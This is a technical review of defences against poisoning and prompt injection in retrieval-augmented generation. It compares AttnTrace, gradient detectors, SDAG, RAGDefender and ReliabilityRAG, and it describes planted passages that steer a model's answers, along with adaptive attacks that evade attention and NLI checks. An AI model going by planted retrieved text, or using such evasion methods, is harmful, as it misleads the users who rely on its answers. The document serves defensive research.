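Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that attention averaged over all heads poorly predicted how removing text would affect the answers of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. In one example, the model had to find a kicker's shortest field goal in an American football report. One head attended to the three distances he had kicked, but others attended to unrelated text, and the average gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. The researchers learned a separate coefficient for each head, using 2,000 examples with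 32 random removals each. The weighted scores predicted the effects of removal about as well as methods that test many removals for every new answer, and computing them took less than half the time of a single run of the model.

Attention weights therefore contain information about influence, but a plain average can obscure it. The Attention-Variance Filter's results suggest that the plain average it uses is good enough for Mistral-7B and Llama 2, but an operator would have to check this again for another model.

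Removing one passage at a time can miss the cause of an answer when several passages make the same claim. Suppose that three planted passages all say that three towers of the Sagrada Família are complete. If one is deleted, the other two still support the answer "3", so each passage appears to have almost no influence, although together they caused the answer. Another test gives the model one passage at a time and measures how likely the answer is. This catches duplicates but misses passages that have an effect only in combination.

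Other methods test many combinations of sources. *ContextCite* (2024) removes random groups of sources and estimates from the results how much each source contributed. When a prompt injection had changed the answer, it ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time. *TracLLM* (2025) narrows the search in stages to save time on long inputs. Both still need many runs of the model for each answer.

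A correct citation need not name the passage that caused the answer, so asking the model for its sources is easier but may not reveal the cause. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) distinguish between whether a source could support a claim and whether it caused the claim. They found that Llama 3.1's decision to add a citation relied heavily on simple cues, such as the same name appearing in the question and the document. Similarly, NLI can test whether a passage supports the answer, but not whether the model used it.

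### How AttnTrace scores a passage

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, use attention to investigate an attack after it has happened. They assume that a user, a fact-checker or another defence has already noticed a bad answer, and that the operator wants to know which texts caused it. With the default settings, AttnTrace works as follows:

1. Draw 40% of the texts at random.
2. Run the model on the instruction, the drawn texts and the original answer. For each token in the texts, average the attention it receives from the answer over all layers and heads.
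3. Score each drawn text by the mean of its five highest tokens.
4. Repeat this for 30 random draws. Add up each text's scores and divide by 30, counting zero whenever the text was not drawn.
5. Report the N texts with the highest scores, normally five.

Attention tends to collect on a few tokens, often full stops, so only five count. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model uses these tokens to gather information about the whole sentence. Choudhary and colleagues, by contrast, found that the most attended tokens in poisoned passages were typically words from the target answer. Both explanations support counting only a few tokens.

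The random draws are meant to counter attention dispersion, in which several texts that support the same answer divide the attention between them. This follows from the formula for attention weights. Suppose that m tokens all push the model towards the same answer, and that their match scores s differ by at most Δ. Then

largest weight among them ≤ 1 / (1 + (m − 1)e^(−Δ))

If m tokens have equal attention scores, none of them can receive more than 1/m of the attention. A single token could take nearly all of it, but with ten equally scored tokens, none could take more than a tenth. If the ten scores differ by up to 1, the limit rises to 23%. Attackers who write several passages for one target answer tend to produce similar tokens, which keeps the differences between their scores small.

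Wang and colleagues then replace Δ with a measure of how much the tokens' internal representations vary. The resulting limit is informative only if the tokens are very similar, because for any fixed amount of variation it eventually rises back towards 1 as m grows. Their measurements on HotpotQA are more convincing. As they added more PoisonedRAG texts while keeping the total length constant, the highest weight on any poisoned token fell steadily.

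Drawing a subset separates the duplicates. If five of the 50 texts are planted and each draw contains 20, a planted text that is drawn appears with 1.6 of the other four on average, and with none of them about one time in eight. Its score rises because fewer duplicates compete with it for attention. The method also adds some noise. A text appears in 12 of the 30 draws on average, but step 4 always divides by 30, so a text that happens to be drawn more often gets a higher score.

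### Accuracy and running time

Wang and colleagues tested this on PoisonedRAG, with 100 questions per dataset and five planted texts per question. The retriever returned 50 texts, and Llama 3.1 8B answered. Each method had to select five texts. The table shows the share of selected texts that were planted and the time for one answer.

| Method | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO | Seconds (NQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
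| Remove one text at a time | 24% | 27% | 34% | 32.5 |
| Use one text at a time | 87% | 77% | 74% | 1.8 |
| ContextCite | 83% | 74% | 74% | 179.5 |
| TracLLM | 89% | 80% | 78% | 144.2 |
| Average attention | 87% | 75% | 84% | 0.8 |
| Attention with learned head coefficients | 66% | 66% | 60% | 1.7 |
| AttnTrace | 96% | 95% | 89% | 8.5 |

Removing one text at a time does badly, as expected when five texts support the same answer. This result is also relevant to the older dispute about attention, because disagreement with a removal test doesn't prove that attention is wrong.

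AttnTrace is about 17 times as fast as TracLLM and more accurate. Plain average attention is ten times faster than AttnTrace and still finds most of the planted texts, so attention is a strong signal even without refinement. The learned coefficients did worse than the plain average at this task, but better at finding injected instructions in long documents. Wang and colleagues suggest that the useful attention heads may differ between tasks.

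AttnTrace's claim to beat the state of the art holds for general-purpose tracing methods. RAGOrigin, a tracer built specifically for RAG, identified planted texts with 97% to 99% precision on the same three datasets and took about four seconds. When an attacker split one instruction into four pieces and scattered them through a long document, AttnTrace's precision was 78% to 84%, compared with 32% to 33% for RAGOrigin, which scores each text independently.

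Wang and colleagues also tested whether the answers depended on the texts that AttnTrace identified. With three planted texts per NQ question, deleting the five identified texts cut the ASR of PoisonedRAG from 49% to 4%. Without any attack, the model gave the target answer 6% of the time. When GPT-5 wrote the answers and Llama 3.1 was used for tracing, the ASR fell from 42% to 4%. This is good evidence that attention can be used to find the passages responsible for an answer, and that a second model can often do the scoring. But because only three texts were planted, at least two of the five deleted texts were legitimate, and the ASR does not measure whether the system could still answer correctly without them.

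AttnTrace also withstood an adaptive attack in which Wang and colleagues optimised an injected text to produce the target answer while drawing little attention. The attack succeeded on at least 94% of 50 NQ questions, but AttnTrace identified the injected text every time. This looks better than the Attention-Variance Filter's record against adaptive attacks. However, the text was still an open instruction to the model, not fluent false evidence. The attack also reduced the average attention to all the text's tokens, whereas AttnTrace scores only the top five, so an attack that targeted those might do better.

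### Token influence attribution

Chen and colleagues, whose detector looks for the same influential words in several passages, use gradients in place of attention weights. A gradient measures how strongly an output would respond to a tiny change in an input. Their score for a token with embedding x (the list of numbers that represents it) is

influence(x) = ‖ ∇ₓ log P(y | input) ‖

where y is a fixed phrase, "Yes, the answer is:". The score is closer to a causal test than attention is, because it concerns the effect of changing the input. But it covers only very small changes, and y is not the answer that the model actually gives.

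The detector runs before the model answers, in two phases. It first takes the five most influential tokens in each passage, leaving out punctuation, very common words and words from the question. It joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and keeps those that recur in enough passages as candidates. The detector then puts each candidate in place of y and finds the three most influential tokens in each passage. If any of these tokens recur in enough passages, it raises an alert.

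Chen and colleagues tested the detector with six models on PoisonedRAG, using five planted texts per question and five retrieved passages. At the most sensitive thresholds, it caught over 90% of poisoned sets for nearly every model. On NQ and MS-MARCO, it also identified part of the target answer about 90% of the time. With stricter thresholds, it flagged fewer than 8% of clean sets. These detection and false-alarm rates come from different settings, so they can't be combined. At the balanced setting, three of the models caught 88% of poisoned sets and flagged 13% of clean ones. If one retrieved set in 100 were poisoned, there would be about 15 false alarms for every attack caught. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend the detector for initial screening, not for blocking answers automatically.

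The detector was faster than RAGForensics, which asks a language model to check the texts. With Llama 3.1 and Phi-4-mini, the detector took just over a second per question, while RAGForensics took 5 to 9 seconds.

Wang and colleagues had also tried gradients, but only 11% of the texts this method flagged on NQ were planted. The results probably differ because Wang and colleagues ranked whole texts by their gradients, while Chen and colleagues use gradients only to pick out words and then rely on repetition across passages. Chen and colleagues' false-alarm rate depends heavily on which words are picked, and it rose from 13% to 73% when they stopped excluding punctuation.

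Honest agreement caused many of the false alarms: at the balanced setting, 40% of them pointed to the correct answer.

### Influence is not falsity

These results mostly support the premise that attention tracks a passage's influence on the answer, at least when the answer is short and the passage states it directly. They don't justify assuming that an influential passage is false.

If a single honest passage leads the model to answer that five towers are complete, AttnTrace should rank that passage first, just as it would rank a planted passage that led to the answer "3". Both rankings would identify the source correctly, but neither would show which number is correct. In the tests of AttnTrace, the answer was already known to be bad before the tracing began. A filter that runs on every question has to work without that information. Measuring influence more accurately would not solve this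 problem, and might even make the filter more likely to delete the only passage that holds the correct answer.

Dispersion also helps explain why the Attention-Variance Filter needs several honest passages that agree. They divide the attention between them, so a single planted passage stands out. A filter that used random draws like AttnTrace's would still need these passages, because the draws would raise the scores of all the passages behind the current answer, whether planted or honest.

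Attribution can still narrow down what another method has to check. Wang and colleagues tested this with DataSentinel, which detects injected instructions. Given whole documents of about 11,000 words, it flagged every clean one. Given only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, it flagged 6% of the clean documents and missed between 0% and 21% of the attacks. A detector can recognise an injected instruction by its wording, but not a false number of towers, so checking that number would require other evidence about the basilica.

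## Sparse Document Attention: stopping passages from influencing one another

*Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2026) introduced Sparse Document Attention RAG (SDAG), a defence that changes how attention works by stopping the retrieved passages from attending to one another. Unlike the Attention-Variance Filter, SDAG does not measure attention or try to find and delete the poisoned passage. The model answers from the whole retrieved set in a single run.

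### The block mask

Most current language models use causal attention, in which each token can attend to itself and to earlier tokens but not to later ones. As the model processes a passage, it therefore mixes in information from the passages before it. If the planted passage about the Sagrada Família comes before an honest one, the model's internal representation of the honest passage depends partly on the false claim that three towers are complete. An answer based on the honest passage then relies on this altered representation.

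SDAG closes this route with a mask, a table of ones and zeros that fixes which tokens can attend to which. A(r, c) is 1 if token r can attend to token c. This requires that c does not come after r and that at least one of the following is true:

- c belongs to the instruction at the start of the prompt.
- r belongs to the question or the answer.
- r and c belong to the same passage.

Otherwise A(r, c) is 0. The same mask applies in every layer and head.

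As an example, take a prompt with the instruction "Answer", the passages "Five started" and "Three finished", and the question "Towers?". If each word is one token, the mask is as follows, with a row for each r and a column for each c:

| | Answer | Five | started | Three | finished | Towers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| started | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
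| Three | 1 | **0** | **0** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| finished | 1 | **0** | **0** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Towers? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary causal attention would have ones in the four bold positions. The question and the answer can still attend to both passages, so the model can compare them. RobustRAG isolates passages more strictly by giving the model only one passage at a time.

SDAG needs no training, but the operator must be able to change the model's attention mask. This rules out models available only through a commercial interface. The Attention-Variance Filter can use a second model in such cases, but SDAG can't, because the mask has to act inside the model that generates the answer.

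### Two defences for comparison

Dekel and colleagues compared SDAG with two earlier defences. Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, designed the first, RAGDefender, which relies on planted passages resembling one another. It has two stages:

1. Estimate the number N of poisoned passages. For questions that one passage can answer, RAGDefender splits the retrieved set into two clusters and picks out five key words. If more than half of the passages contain most of these words, N is the size of the larger cluster. Otherwise it is the size of the smaller one. For multi-step questions, N is the number of passages whose mean and median similarity to the others are both above the values for the whole set.
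2. Find the N(N − 1)/2 most similar pairs of passages, or one pair if N is 1. Score each passage by adding up the squared similarities of its pairs, and delete the N passages with the highest scores.

Kim and colleagues illustrate this with three passages that name Marseille, Strasbourg and Toulouse as the capital of France, and one that describes Paris as the heart of the country. The false passages have similarities of 0.28 to 0.33 with one another and only 0.10 to 0.14 with the accurate one, so RAGDefender deletes all three. But three accurate passages that named Paris as the capital would probably resemble one another just as much.

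RAGDefender works well when there are many planted passages. When they outnumbered the others four to one on NQ, it cut the ASR against Google's Gemini from 89% to 2%. On MS-MARCO, the mean similarity was 0.976 among planted passages and 0.309 among honest ones. The contrast may be smaller in practice, because each honest set in these tests held one passage with the answer and several only loosely related ones. A single planted passage has no near-copy for RAGDefender to detect. If N is 1, RAGDefender deletes one of the two most similar passages, and both may be honest.

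The second defence is Discern-and-Answer, which *Why So Gullible?* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) proposed in two versions. The first trains a classifier to recognise altered passages, and the second tells the language model to find and ignore them before it answers. Dekel and colleagues used the second version, which is a weak baseline according to the original results, although they describe it as highly effective. When Hong and colleagues put a wrong name in place of the answer in a quarter of the NQ passages, only 32% of the passages GPT-3.5 flagged had been altered, compared with 96% of those the trained classifier flagged. Across all levels of alteration, the instruction raised average accuracy only from 40.1% to 41.3%.

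### Results with one or more poisoned passages

Dekel and colleagues drew 1,000 questions each from NQ, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, about ten times the usual number. Three retrievers (E5, Contriever and BM25) searched 21 million 100-word Wikipedia passages and returned 5 or 10 of them. Llama 8B, Qwen 7B and Mistral 7B wrote the answers. For each question, GPT-4o generated five PoisonedRAG texts with the same target answer. The main tests placed one of these directly in the retrieved set, as the last passage before the question.

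The next table gives robust accuracy and ASR for Llama and E5 with one poisoned passage among five.

| Method | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | NQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 15% / 68% | 54% / 47% | 33% / 41% |
| Discern-and-Answer | 16% / 64% | 59% / 40% | 34% / 38% |
| RAGDefender | 10% / 70% | 49% / 43% | 28% / 33% |
| SDAG | 23% / 41% | 69% / 20% | 37% / 17% |
| SDAG with Discern-and-Answer | 23% / 38% | 71% / 17% | 37% / 21% |
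| SDAG with RAGDefender | 15% / 50% | 59% / 25% | 31% / 17% |

SDAG clearly beats both earlier defences here. RAGDefender gives lower accuracy than no defence, as one would expect if it often deletes honest passages. But SDAG reduces the ASR much more than it raises accuracy. On NQ, the ASR falls by 24 points and accuracy rises by only 4, so most of the questions that no longer get the target answer get another wrong answer. Dekel and colleagues suggest that these wrong answers come from honest passages or from the model's parametric knowledge.

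With ten passages instead of five, RAGDefender did much better against a single planted passage. Its ASR on HotpotQA was 25%, slightly below SDAG's 28%. This may be because it deletes more passages. For multi-step questions, its estimate N can reach five with ten passages but only two with five.

The ranking changes when the attacker has several passages. These are the NQ results for ten retrieved passages, again with Llama and E5. When there were two or three poisoned passages, Dekel and colleagues placed them at random positions.

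| Method | 1 poisoned | 2 poisoned | 3 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 35% / 36% | 27% / 47% | 20% / 55% |
| Discern-and-Answer | 35% / 32% | 32% / 42% | 25% / 51% |
| RAGDefender | 35% / 18% | 35% / 19% | 38% / 20% |
| SDAG | 37% / 10% | 28% / 24% | 20% / 43% |
| SDAG with Discern-and-Answer | 36% / 10% | 29% / 23% | 23% / 37% |
| SDAG with RAGDefender | 31% / 6% | 31% / 12% | 34% / 14% |

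SDAG alone loses most of its advantage once three passages are planted, whereas RAGDefender's results hardly change. Combining the two gives the lowest ASR, and Dekel and colleagues call the combination the new state of the art for attacks with several passages. On NQ, however, its accuracy is 4 points below RAGDefender alone.

SDAG also helped a larger model, cutting the ASR of Llama 70B on NQ from 39% to 18% with five passages. The size of the benefit is less certain. The tables count an attack as successful only if the answer contains the target string. By that measure, the ASR for Llama 8B on NQ was 17% with SDAG and 41% without it. When another language model judged the answers, the figures were 28% and 53%. The paper also reports ASRs of 25% and 27% for SDAG in tests that appear to use the same set-up as the 17% result.

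### Where the improvement comes from

Dekel and colleagues argue that causal attention lets a poisoned passage damage the model's representation of honest ones. To test this, they stored representations of honest passages computed with causal attention and with SDAG, then had Llama answer from one stored passage at a time. The first token of the correct answer had an average probability of 0.049 with causal attention and 0.060 with SDAG, a statistically significant difference.

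However, this damage can't explain the main results for a single poisoned passage. The planted passage came last, so under causal attention the honest passages could not attend to it, and it could not have altered them. If the experiment with stored representations used the same order, the honest passages must have affected one another.

Further tests on NQ placed the planted passage first, where it can affect every honest passage. Averaged over 18 combinations of model, retriever and number of passages, SDAG reduced the ASR by 21 points when the planted passage came first and by 18 points when it came last, where it can affect none of them. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from something other than stopping the planted passage from influencing the honest ones.

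One possibility is that the mask stops the planted passage from drawing on the honest ones. Another comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Entropy is a Key Factor*, who studied separate encoding without any attack. They measured how widely a token spreads its attention with the entropy

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the attention weight on each earlier token. When the model encoded parts of the input separately, the entropy of the question's attention was unusually high. If SDAG has the same effect, no single passage can dominate the answer as easily. This would explain why the ASR falls so much more than accuracy rises, but Dekel and colleagues did not measure it.

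### The cost without an attack

The mask makes a model that hasn't been fine-tuned with it less accurate on clean questions. Dekel and colleagues tested this on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, giving the models only the passages needed for the answer. They then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 other questions with the mask in place.

| Model | Ordinary attention | SDAG | SDAG after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
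| Llama | 78% | 71% | 92% |
| Qwen | 78% | 75% | 79% |
| Mistral | 79% | 73% | 80% |

Short fine-tuning recovers the loss, but the comparison favours SDAG because the models with ordinary attention had no such training. *Block-Attention for Efficient Prefilling* (Ma, Wang and Lan, 2024) provides a fairer comparison. Its method encodes passages separately so that a system can save time by storing its work on a passage and reusing it for other questions. Without training, this cut a Llama 3.1 model's average accuracy on four question sets from 66.1% to 49.9%. Training raised it to 70.0%, slightly below the 71.3% reached by a model with the same training data and ordinary attention.

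An operator who skips the training may lose more accuracy than the HotpotQA test suggests, because that test used few passages and no irrelevant ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on inputs of about 8,000 tokens fell from 60% to 51% when they split the context into 4 blocks, and to 42% with 16 blocks. They also found that the loss shrinks when all blocks can attend to a shared piece of text at the start. SDAG's instruction serves as this shared text, which may be why SDAG lost less accuracy than the untrained model of Ma and colleagues.

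Multi-step questions are a particular concern. *Read the Route* (2026) identified attention heads that pick out the next passage needed to answer such a question. When the model read the passages together, these heads ranked the right passage first 55% of the time on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions. When it encoded each passage separately, the heads did worse than ordinary text embeddings. The HotpotQA results show that a model can still combine facts under SDAG, but choosing the right facts from ten passages is harder than using the two or so it needs.

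Dekel and colleagues do not report how the fine-tuned models perform under attack. If SDAG works partly by spreading attention more evenly, the training that restores accuracy might also restore some of the planted passage's influence.

### Poisoned passages that lie close to honest ones

Dekel and colleagues averaged the embeddings (vectors) of the honest passages to find their centre. Each question had five planted texts, and they chose either the one nearest to this centre or the one farthest from it.

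With SDAG and the E5 retriever on NQ, the near texts had an ASR of 23% to 33% across the three models, compared with 15% to 23% for the far texts. Dekel and colleagues conclude that planted passages are more effective when they are close to the honest ones. The evidence is weaker for ordinary attention, where the ASR was only 3 to 5 points higher for near texts. With the other two retrievers, the gap under SDAG was at most 3 points, and there was no gap in three of the six cases.

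They also sorted questions by whether the planted passage lay farther from the centre than the greatest distance between any two honest passages. In all nine combinations of model and retriever, distant passages were 4 to 17 points less successful against SDAG. With ordinary attention, they were slightly more successful in five of the nine. Another weakness of this comparison is that a planted passage counts as distant more easily when the honest passages lie close together. Honest passages that lie close together may also give the same answer, which would make the question easier to defend.

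In a related adaptive attack, GPT-4o rewrote the planted text to overlap with the honest passages. The ASR against SDAG was 17.8%, about the same as for an ordinary PoisonedRAG text, so SDAG withstood the attack. This also suggests that copying honest content is not enough to gain the advantage of a near passage.

Even if closeness doesn't help the attacker much, it is a problem for defences that look for outliers in embedding space. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) describes a detector that scores each document by its distance from the centre of the corpus:

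d(x) = 1 − cos(embedding of x, mean embedding of the corpus)

A similar score for the retrieved set would catch distant passages first and miss those close to the benign ones, so under SDAG it would tend to remove the less dangerous texts. RAGDefender instead looks for passages that are too close to one another, but a single planted passage may be neither distant from the others nor too close to them. The Attention-Variance Filter avoids this particular problem because it measures influence on the answer, not distance between passages.

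Making a geometric filter more sensitive can also make it intervene on more clean questions. The filter in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (2026) intervened on 92% of poisoned questions but also on 90% of clean ones, and removed about half of the five retrieved passages on average. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) analyses checks on documents as they enter a corpus and concludes that these checks have a similar limit, because they can't separate a coordinated set of planted documents from a genuine batch on the same topic without too many false alarms.

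Embeddings mostly capture a passage's topic, so "five towers are complete" and "three towers are complete" should have very similar embeddings, although they give different answers to the same question.

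## ReliabilityRAG: keeping the largest set of passages that do not contradict each other

A model trained for natural language inference (NLI) can detect when two statements on the same topic contradict each other, which embeddings cannot do. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence that uses NLI to find the largest group of retrieved passages in which no two contradict each other. The language model then answers from that group alone. The defence is designed for AI search products, where passages arrive in ranked order, and it uses the ranking to break ties.

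### From passages to a contradiction graph

ReliabilityRAG compares answers drawn from the passages, not the passages themselves. It works as follows:

1. The language model answers the question from each passage separately. The system discards any passage that produces "I don't know".
2. The NLI model reads each pair of remaining answers and outputs the probability that they contradict each other. If this is at least 0.5, a threshold called β, the system draws an edge between the two passages.
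3. The system finds the largest set of passages with no edge between any two of them. If several sets are equally large, it takes the one with the best-ranked passages.
4. The language model answers the question again from the full text of the passages in that set.

The second step produces a contradiction graph, in which nodes are passages and edges connect passages that contradict each other. A set of nodes with no edges between them is an independent set, and a largest such set is a maximum independent set. The system finds a maximum independent set by checking every subset. Ten passages have 1,024 subsets and twenty have about a million, which an ordinary processor can check in milliseconds.

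To break a tie between sets of equal size, the system compares their ranks in order from best to worst. It chooses the set with the better rank at the first difference, so it prefers {1, 2, 3} to {1, 2, 5}. It always prefers a larger set to a smaller one, however low the larger set's passages rank.

Comparing answers partly solves a problem with comparing whole passages. The genuine report that work has started on five towers doesn't contradict the planted claim that three are complete. But if the language model reads each passage alone and answers "5" and "3", the conflict becomes visible. Comparing answers also exposes an injected instruction, because the instruction makes the model give the target answer.

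The disadvantage is that if a passage contains only half of the answer to a multi-step question, the model may answer "I don't know" from it, and the passage is then discarded. Shen and colleagues did not test the method on a set of multi-step questions.

### Four against two, and three against three

Suppose that six passages about the basilica yield these answers:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
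|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

A perfect NLI model finds a contradiction between every passage that says 5 and every passage that says 3. This gives eight edges: 1–3, 2–3, 4–3, 5–3, 1–6, 2–6, 4–6 and 5–6. Passages with the same answer have no edges between them. An independent set cannot mix the two answers, so the largest one is {1, 2, 4, 5}, and the system deletes the two planted passages, 3 and 6.

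Suppose the passage at rank 5 also says 3. There are then nine edges and two largest sets, {1, 2, 4} and {3, 5, 6}. The system keeps the first because it contains rank 1. If the attacker held rank 1 instead, the system would keep the planted set and delete all the honest passages, whereas an undefended model would at least have received both answers.

Ranking can also compensate for an NLI error. In their conference slides, Shen and colleagues use a question about the best-selling phone in the United States. Three honest passages yield "iPhone 14", "iPhone 14" and "iPhone", and two planted ones at ranks 4 and 5 yield "fakePhone". In the paper's version of the graph, the largest sets are {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5}, because the NLI model missed the contradictions between passage 5 and passages 1 and 2. Breaking the tie by rank selects the honest set, {1, 2, 3}.

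ReliabilityRAG is meant for attackers who remain in the minority, so neither the graph nor the ranking helps when planted passages form the largest consistent group. Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt the contradiction graph and tested it with five planted passages per question and ten retrieved passages. It missed 79% to 100% of the planted passages that the retriever returned. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) works against coordinated groups by treating a large, closely matching group as a warning sign. Its filter clusters the passages by meaning and deletes the most suspicious cluster of three or more. In 862 of 900 attacked cases, all the planted passages fell into a single cluster.

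### The guarantee and its conditions

If the NLI model is perfect and k′ of the k passages are planted, with k′ less than k/2, the honest passages are guaranteed to be the unique largest independent set. They don't contradict one another, so they form an independent set of more than k/2 passages. An independent set that includes a planted passage can't include any honest one, so it has at most k′ members.

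Real NLI models make mistakes. Let m = k − k′ be the number of honest passages, a the chance that the model reports a false contradiction between two honest answers, and b the chance that it misses a contradiction between an honest answer and a planted one. Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of selecting any planted passage falls exponentially as k grows, provided that

k′ ≤ k/5

a < c/m

b < ((1 − c)m − 1) / ((1 + d) × 2.718 × m)

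for a constant c between 0 and 1/2 and a constant d between 0 and 1. With ten passages, two of them planted, and c = 1/4, the false-contradiction rate must be below 3.1% and the miss rate below about 23%.

The proof has two parts. First, if false contradictions are rare enough, there are almost certainly at most cm of them among the honest passages. Removing one passage for each false contradiction leaves at least (1 − c)m honest passages that do not contradict each other, or six of the eight in this example.

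Second, a planted passage can enter a set of that size only if the NLI model misses its contradiction with every honest member. With five honest members and a 20% miss rate, the chance of this is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. There are 112 ways to combine one of the two planted passages with five of the eight honest ones, so the chance that at least one of these combinations passes is at most 3.6%.

For ten passages, however, the theorem guarantees little, because the first part of its proof allows a failure rate of up to 75%. Shen and colleagues therefore also simulated 5,000 random graphs for each setting, with a false-contradiction rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20% or 40%. Planted passages almost never entered a maximum set until there were about three among ten passages or seven among twenty.

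Both the proof and the simulation treat the NLI errors as independent, which is doubtful for short answers. If five honest passages all yield "5", the NLI model compares the planted answer with the same text five times. It will probably catch all five contradictions or miss them all, so the chance of a complete miss could be close to 20% instead of 0.03%. An attacker can also choose wording that the model tends to misjudge. False text presented as a later update, as in *PURPOSE* (2026), may not produce a contradiction. By contrast, RobustRAG's guarantee holds whatever the attacker writes.

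Adding honest passages also makes the condition on false contradictions stricter, because c/m shrinks. The NLI model that Shen and colleagues used is about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% accurate on a deliberately difficult one. These figures reflect all confusions among the three labels, so they don't directly give a or b, and it is unclear from them whether a is low enough.

Another difficulty is that k counts only relevant passages. In the original test sets, the right answer appeared word for word in an average of 26% of the passages for each RealtimeQA question, 31% for NQ and 19% for TriviaQA. Only two or three of ten passages would therefore contain the answer. One planted passage would then make up at least a quarter of the relevant passages, above the theorem's limit of one fifth.

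### Sampling when there are many passages

Fifty passages have too many subsets to check one by one. Shen and colleagues therefore developed a second version that samples passages according to rank:

1. Give each passage a weight proportional to 0.9^(rank − 1).
2. Draw two passages at random according to these weights, and have the language model answer from the pair.
3. Repeat this 20 times.
4. Build a contradiction graph from the 20 answers, find the maximum independent set, and answer from the passages behind it.

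The weights are much higher near the top of the list. With 50 passages, rank 1 has 10% of the total weight, rank 25 has 0.8%, and rank 50 has 0.06%. A planted passage at rank 1 will almost certainly appear in at least one pair, while one at rank 50 has about a 2% chance of doing so.

The sampling version also has a guarantee. If planted passages hold a share η of the weight, a random pair contains only honest passages with probability (1 − η)². For η = 0.1, this is 81%. Shen and colleagues calculate that there is then at least a 97.9% probability that at least half of the 20 pairs contain only honest passages, and they present this probability as the chance of a robust answer.

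That conclusion depends on a contradiction check that works whenever half the pairs are clean. But ReliabilityRAG's theorem for an imperfect NLI model holds only if at most a fifth of the items are contaminated. With η = 0.1, the chance of that is about 67%.

Their experiments also show a much higher failure rate. A single planted passage at rank 1 has a weight of about 0.1, as in the calculation, yet it entered the final set for 61% of RealtimeQA questions with Mistral-7B. Shen and colleagues point out that the planted passage gains weight when the system removes irrelevant ones. The attack can still fail when the planted passage is in the final set, because the model may also see honest passages, and the ASR at rank 1 was about 22%.

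### Accuracy and running time

Shen and colleagues used 100 questions from RealtimeQA, 500 each from NQ and TriviaQA, and 50 requests for biographies. Google Search supplied the passages, and Mistral-7B, Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers. In the main tests, they replaced the passage at a chosen rank with a planted one that repeated a false statement or instruction ten times, or three times for biographies. GPT-4o graded the answers.

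The table gives average results for the three models with ten retrieved passages and prompt injection as the attack. Each cell shows the score without an attack, then with an attack at rank 1, then with an attack at rank 10. The biography scores run from 0 to 100 and measure accuracy, coverage and coherence.

| Method | RealtimeQA | NQ | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 68% / 49% / 30% | 60% / 36% / 21% | 76 / 65 / 13 |
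| RobustRAG (keyword) | 64% / 61% / 62% | 53% / 51% / 52% | 59 / 57 / 57 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 72% / 68% / 68% | 62% / 57% / 61% | 76 / 73 / 74 |

ReliabilityRAG protects the answers without lowering clean accuracy. It scores 6 to 9 points higher than RobustRAG on the two question sets and 16 to 17 points higher on biographies. This is probably because it gives the model whole passages for the final answer, while RobustRAG gives it only keywords, a difference that matters most for long answers.

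The results for planted false statements were similar on RealtimeQA, where ReliabilityRAG averaged 69% and RobustRAG 60% with the attack at rank 1. Both averaged 59% on TriviaQA in the same test. Shen and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA that needed no GPT-4o grading. ReliabilityRAG again did better, scoring 68% against RobustRAG's 50% with Mistral-7B and an injection at rank 10.

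The biography results don't show that NLI can check long answers in general. Most NLI models are trained on pairs of sentences, whereas a biography may contain dozens of claims. One wrong date among many correct facts could go unnoticed, and a small disagreement between two honest biographies could create an edge. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their planted texts were relatively short and that complex long answers need more work.

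For tests with several planted passages, Shen and colleagues replaced every passage that lacked the right answer with a rewritten version of one that contained it. An ordinary search would rarely return so many passages that agree. When injections occupied the four lowest of ten ranks, ReliabilityRAG reached about 52% accuracy with Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, compared with 26% for RobustRAG.

On a high-end graphics processor, Mistral-7B took 0.61 seconds per question with the defence and 0.17 seconds without it. Reading the passages separately took 0.27 seconds, the NLI checks took 0.03 seconds, and the search for the set took less than a thousandth of a second. With 50 passages and sampling, the defended system took 1.32 seconds and the undefended one took 0.25 seconds.

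### How much depends on the NLI model?

Shen and colleagues replaced the NLI model with a related one, and then randomly reversed some of the original model's predictions. The next table shows accuracy for Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA under prompt injection. The first three columns cover 10 passages, and the last three cover 50 passages with sampling.

| NLI model | Rank 1 of 10 | Rank 5 of 10 | Rank 10 of 10 | Rank 1 of 50 | Rank 25 of 50 | Rank 50 of 50 |
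|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68% | not reported | 60% | 54% | 68% | 72% |
| Alternative | 68% | 68% | 62% | 53% | 70% | 71% |
| Original, 10% reversed | 65% | 67% | 66% | 59% | 69% | 69% |
| Original, 30% reversed | 64% | 62% | 62% | 62% | 67% | 65% |
| Original, 50% reversed | 55% | 54% | 51% | 42% | 66% | 65% |
| No defence | 49% | not reported | 12% | 41% | 20% | 9% |

Using the alternative NLI model hardly changes the results. Changing the threshold β between 0.2 and 0.8 also makes little difference, because the contradiction probabilities are usually close to 0 or 1.

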